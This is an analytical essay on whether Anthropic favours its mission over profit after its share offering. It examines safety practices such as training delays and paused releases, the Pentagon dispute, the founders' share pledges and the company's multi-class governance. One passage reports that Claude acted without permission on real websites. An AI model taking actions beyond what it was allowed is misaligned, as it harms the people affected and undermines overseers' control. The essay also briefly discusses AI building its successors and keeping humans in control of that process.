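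A newer practice offers a clearer test of whether there is a race to the top. In November, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind adopts a similar wait in 2027 without a law requiring it, Anthropic's example will be the most likely reason. If neither does, a race to the top will be less plausible.

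Anthropic also wants laws to hold everyone to such practices, and its *Public Benefit Report* web page lists this among five goals by which the company judges its mission. Amodei's November essay outlines a federal law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also let the government block dangerous models and would impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

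Critics call Anthropic's lobbying self-serving. Its proposals would affect companies differently. A waiting period would hurt the leading developer most, because it would delay use of the best model, but audits and risk assessments are easier for a $1.5 trillion company to afford than for a start-up.

### Does Anthropic speed up the race?

Amodei concedes that leading the field "also accelerates the field". His critics think this harm outweighs the benefits of leading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which a coalition published in response to the share offering, charges that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, the psychologist Steven Pinker and some people who run other AI companies. Their camps disagree about most things in AI, so the list is more interesting than a petition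 from one movement, but it doesn't provide new evidence about the race.

By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's main business plan is to use AI to build better AI (recursive self-improvement), and the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A month later, Amodei wrote that letting models build their successors without any human involvement would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company. The two positions are compatible if people stay in charge of the process. But Anthropic now has to automate research fast enough to satisfy investors and slowly enough to keep control of it.

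Nobody has measured how much faster AI has developed because of Anthropic. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, removing Anthropic today would delay the most capable models by a few months at most. Anthropic's effect since 2021 could be larger, because each of its releases may have pushed rivals to release their own models sooner. Internal records from those rivals could show whether this happened.

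Some invented numbers show why the answer matters. Suppose that each extra month of preparation lowers the risk of a catastrophe by half a percentage point and that Anthropic's safety practices lower it by two points. Anthropic would then have reduced the risk by half a point overall if it brought dangerous AI forward by three months, but increased it by a point if it did so by six months.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, makes a different objection in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written as So8res (2026). He isn't sure what a company should do if it thinks it can build a dangerous technology more safely than its rivals, but he is confident that it must do everything it can to "change the circumstances" that make racing seem necessary. Amodei's proposal for a federal law, published 11 days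 later, is a step of this kind. Soares would presumably want much more, since Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "infeasible and undesirable".

### What the filing tells investors

Companies selling shares have to warn buyers about what could go wrong. Anthropic's warnings fill about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, and Nolan reports that they include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic says people inside the company share this concern. It also warns that autonomous models could take harmful actions at scale, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

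These warnings carry more weight than a blog post, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. But the threat of lawsuits also leads lawyers to list every risk they can think of. After years of public statements about extinction, Anthropic would have taken a legal risk by leaving it out. The extinction warning is therefore weak evidence of how seriously management takes the danger. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, to make the company sound more normal.

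Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers harms only if they could become costs to Anthropic. The filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills, although a doctor whose skills fade is harmed whether or not the share price moves. Prospectuses normally work this way, so Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about harms to everyone else.

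Anthropic reminds investors on the filing's cover that, as a public benefit corporation, it has a duty to balance profit with its mission, but the filing doesn't specify how much profit the company would give up. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this duty could lead some investors to discount the stock, though the price shows little sign that they did.

Anthropic reports on its public benefit separately, in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). It promises to publish such a report every year, which is more often than Delaware requires. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, presents the report as "concrete proof of our progress". One example is that the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. Another is that people defending computer systems used Claude to find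 more than 33,000 serious security flaws.

These achievements are useful, but most are outputs rather than outcomes. A faster report helps patients only if someone acts on it sooner, and a flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it. Chakravorti likewise complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results. One of the report's five goals is for democracies to hold the lead in AI, so Anthropic could count its own lead over Chinese companies as progress on its mission, although someone worried about a race would disagree that it is progress.

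### When a costly act is evidence

If commerce is a means, a company that puts its mission first will take most of the same deals as one that puts profit first. Its ordinary business decisions therefore reveal little about its priorities. Acts that cost money can reveal more, but only if they bring no matching commercial return. Let C be the cost of an act, R the commercial return the company expects from it, and M the value the company places on the act's benefit to the mission. Then:

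- a profit-first company acts if R ≥ C
- a mission-first company acts if R + M ≥ C

An act distinguishes a company that values its mission from a profit-first one only if it costs more than R, the commercial return the company expects from it, but no more than R + M, where M is the value the company places on the benefit to its mission. Suppose that turning down a customer costs $500 million. If the company expects the refusal to attract $600 million of other business, a profit-first company would refuse too. If it expects only $100 million and still refuses, it must value the benefit to its mission at $400 million or more.

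Outsiders rarely know R, so they have to guess. Suppose both kinds of company have a 90% chance of refusing if the return covers the cost. If it doesn't, the mission-first company still has a 90% chance of refusing, but the profit-first company never refuses. An observer who starts with a 50% belief that the company is mission-first, and who thinks there is a 60% chance that the return covers the cost, should raise that belief to about 63% after seeing the refusal. If they think the chance is only 10%, they should raise it to 91%.

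For Anthropic, R is often substantial. In its filing, the company presents safety as attractive to business customers, and Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the company's safety research has "for-profit value" as well as public benefit.

#### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the strongest example of its costly acts. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. After Trump's order to federal agencies, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to national security. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and says customers may delay purchases or demand extra protections. Losing 1% of its revenue in the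 first nine months of 2026 to the dispute would have cost Anthropic over $330 million.

The refusal could have been a commercial decision, meant to appeal to employees, recruits and customers who dislike military uses of AI. Losing a few dozen senior researchers could easily cost Anthropic more than losing a government contract. Its revenue kept growing quickly after February, though the test depends on what the company expected when it refused. But a profit-first company would probably have looked for a compromise when its own government threatened it. If a profit-first company had a 20% chance of refusing and a mission-first company had a 70% chance, the refusal would raise the probability that Anthropic is mission-first from 50% to 78%.

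This would be evidence of Anthropic's priorities, but it wouldn't show that the refusal benefited humanity. Someone could think an elected government should decide how to use a lawful tool. The Pentagon could also buy from a developer with fewer objections, in which case the refusal would change who supplies the AI but not how the military uses it. The courts have split so far. In August, a district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. In September, a divided appeals panel let the Pentagon's label stand, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

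#### The training delay

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and the company would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

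The delay could cost Anthropic a lot of revenue. Its revenue grew by about 45% from the second quarter to the third. If that growth continued and the delay pushed all of it back by six weeks, revenue at any later date would be about 16% lower than without the delay. This is close to a worst case, because Anthropic can keep selling and improving its current models in the meantime.

Anthropic also had a good commercial reason for the delay. The weights are its most valuable product, and any company would want to protect them from theft. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) relays in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. That added roughly $130 billion to the company's value. Other news in the essay or the market may explain the rise, but it is hard to argue that shareholders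 saw the delay as a sacrifice. The announcement also came 11 days after trading began, when a bad reaction could no longer lower the offering price.

In the comments on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one person asked whether the pause was only a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause. METR's embedded staff could check by comparing Anthropic's new schedule with its plan from before it decided to pause.

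The delay may do little for the world even if it was costly. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled its effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

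The 14-day wait got less attention but could matter more. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept this up while AI takes over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about 2 weeks and of nearly all office work by about 4 weeks. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are very uncertain. The group favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, so it was unlikely to be satisfied with six weeks, but it still welcomed the wait as useful practice.

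#### The paused releases

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause costs Anthropic whatever those models would have earned. That loss could soon exceed the cost of the training delay, because Anthropic has already paid to train the finished models and earns nothing from those it doesn't sell.

Commercial self-interest is a strong explanation here too. A model that helped criminals shut down a hospital could bring lawsuits, new laws and lost customers. In October, Anthropic had to admit that Claude had acted without permission on real websites, and the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed the company over safety incidents. OpenAI had similar reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic can also keep using an unreleased model for its own research after the 14 days, so it won't necessarily lose its lead by pausing.

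The evidence will improve with time. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Ortutay that competition, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, could lead companies to rethink their guardrails. If a rival releases a stronger model and Anthropic still waits for its filters, the explanation that it puts profit first will be much less convincing.

#### The founders' pledges

Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Each holds about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offering price, the pledged shares are worth about $16 billion per founder and $112 billion in total. Each founder would keep about $4 billion.

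If the founders follow through, this will cost them an enormous amount personally. It costs Anthropic nothing, however, and may help it recruit idealistic staff. The founders also lose no control, because their votes don't depend on how many shares they own.

The pledges are good evidence that the founders don't mainly want to be rich, but weaker evidence that they would put safety ahead of growth. If a founder with $20 billion in shares gave away 80% of them, a 10% fall in the price would cost the founder about $400 million instead of $2 billion. But a founder who plans to spend the other $16 billion on curing malaria has an unselfish reason to want a high share price until those shares are sold.

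Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into a Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so shareholders bear no real cost until the fund gives something away.

### Who controls Anthropic

Public shareholders have almost no say in whether Anthropic puts its mission or its profits first. The filing creates five classes of stock:

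| Class | Main holders | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | At most 49.9% on general matters |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors the Trust doesn't choose |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
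| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google, and the Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires it |

The founders could sell or give away nearly all their ordinary shares and still control the 50.1%. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote, the 50.1% is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. They lose control of it once their joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

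Anthropic says its Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to provide a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. One of the five seats is empty, and the others are held by Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Anthropic says the Trust is intended to have expertise in AI safety, but none of the four made a career in it. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

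The Trust's power has no end date, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. Many of them joined because they care about safety, but unlike the trustees, they also have much of their wealth in Anthropic's shares. So the Trust is a stronger check on outside investors than on founders and employees who agree.

Listing the shares has made it much easier for investors to sue over the balancing duty. The threshold for listed companies is $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at $83 each. A group of safety campaigners could afford that, as could a hedge fund that thinks Anthropic gives too much weight to humanity's interests.

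### Whether the legal structure changes anything

In her report for AI Now, published on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Lévesque compares Anthropic with OpenAI and Google. She concludes that, despite their very different legal structures, all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" because building AI takes so much money that each has to satisfy investors. If she is right, Anthropic's Trust and charter make little difference.

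Anthropic's computing commitments support Lévesque's explanation. But she claims that the companies resolve *any* tension in favour of financial interest, and a single clear exception would refute that. The best candidate is Anthropic's refusal in the Pentagon dispute. Lévesque could reply that the refusal was good for business in the long run. That might be true, but if every costly act is treated as a long-term investment, no evidence could count against her claim. A weaker claim, that the companies usually favour their financial interest when the stakes are high, fits the record better.

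Three companies are also too few to isolate the effect of legal structure. They compete for the same customers and staff, so each may act like the others to keep up. A Trust could still matter in a rare crisis that none of them has faced in its present form, such as a hostile takeover.

Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School has the opposite worry, that people appointed to guard a mission may have too much power. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, describes the argument Fried makes with Idan Reiter. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts, lawsuits and sales of Unilever stock by state pension funds followed, and Unilever lost at least $20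 billion in market value over the next few months. In 2022 Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent.

Fried says that such directors "could do whatever they wanted", however much damage they did, because Unilever could not easily remove them. He sees the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, after which the directors who worried most about safety left. On this view, directors who guard a mission can hurt investors without helping anyone else, and humanity can't vote them out if they are wrong about what benefits it.

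Both stories also fit the opposite conclusion, that the guardians failed because they had too little power. Unilever overrode the directors, and OpenAI's staff forced the board to give in. The fall in Unilever's value may also have had other causes. And successful guardians may make managers drop a bad plan before anyone outside hears of it, since the tensions at Ben & Jerry's stayed private for two decades.

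Fried rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's because a large enough majority of investors could end the Trust. He expected this threat to stop the trustees from going too far. But he said this in June, before the public filing set out the founders' 50.1%. Public shareholders alone can't outvote the founders, so most of the restraint on the Trust comes from the founders and employees, whose decisions the Trust is supposed to check.

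Fried acknowledges that nobody has tested Anthropic's arrangement under pressure. He says that if it works for 10 or 15 years, somebody may use a structure like it again.
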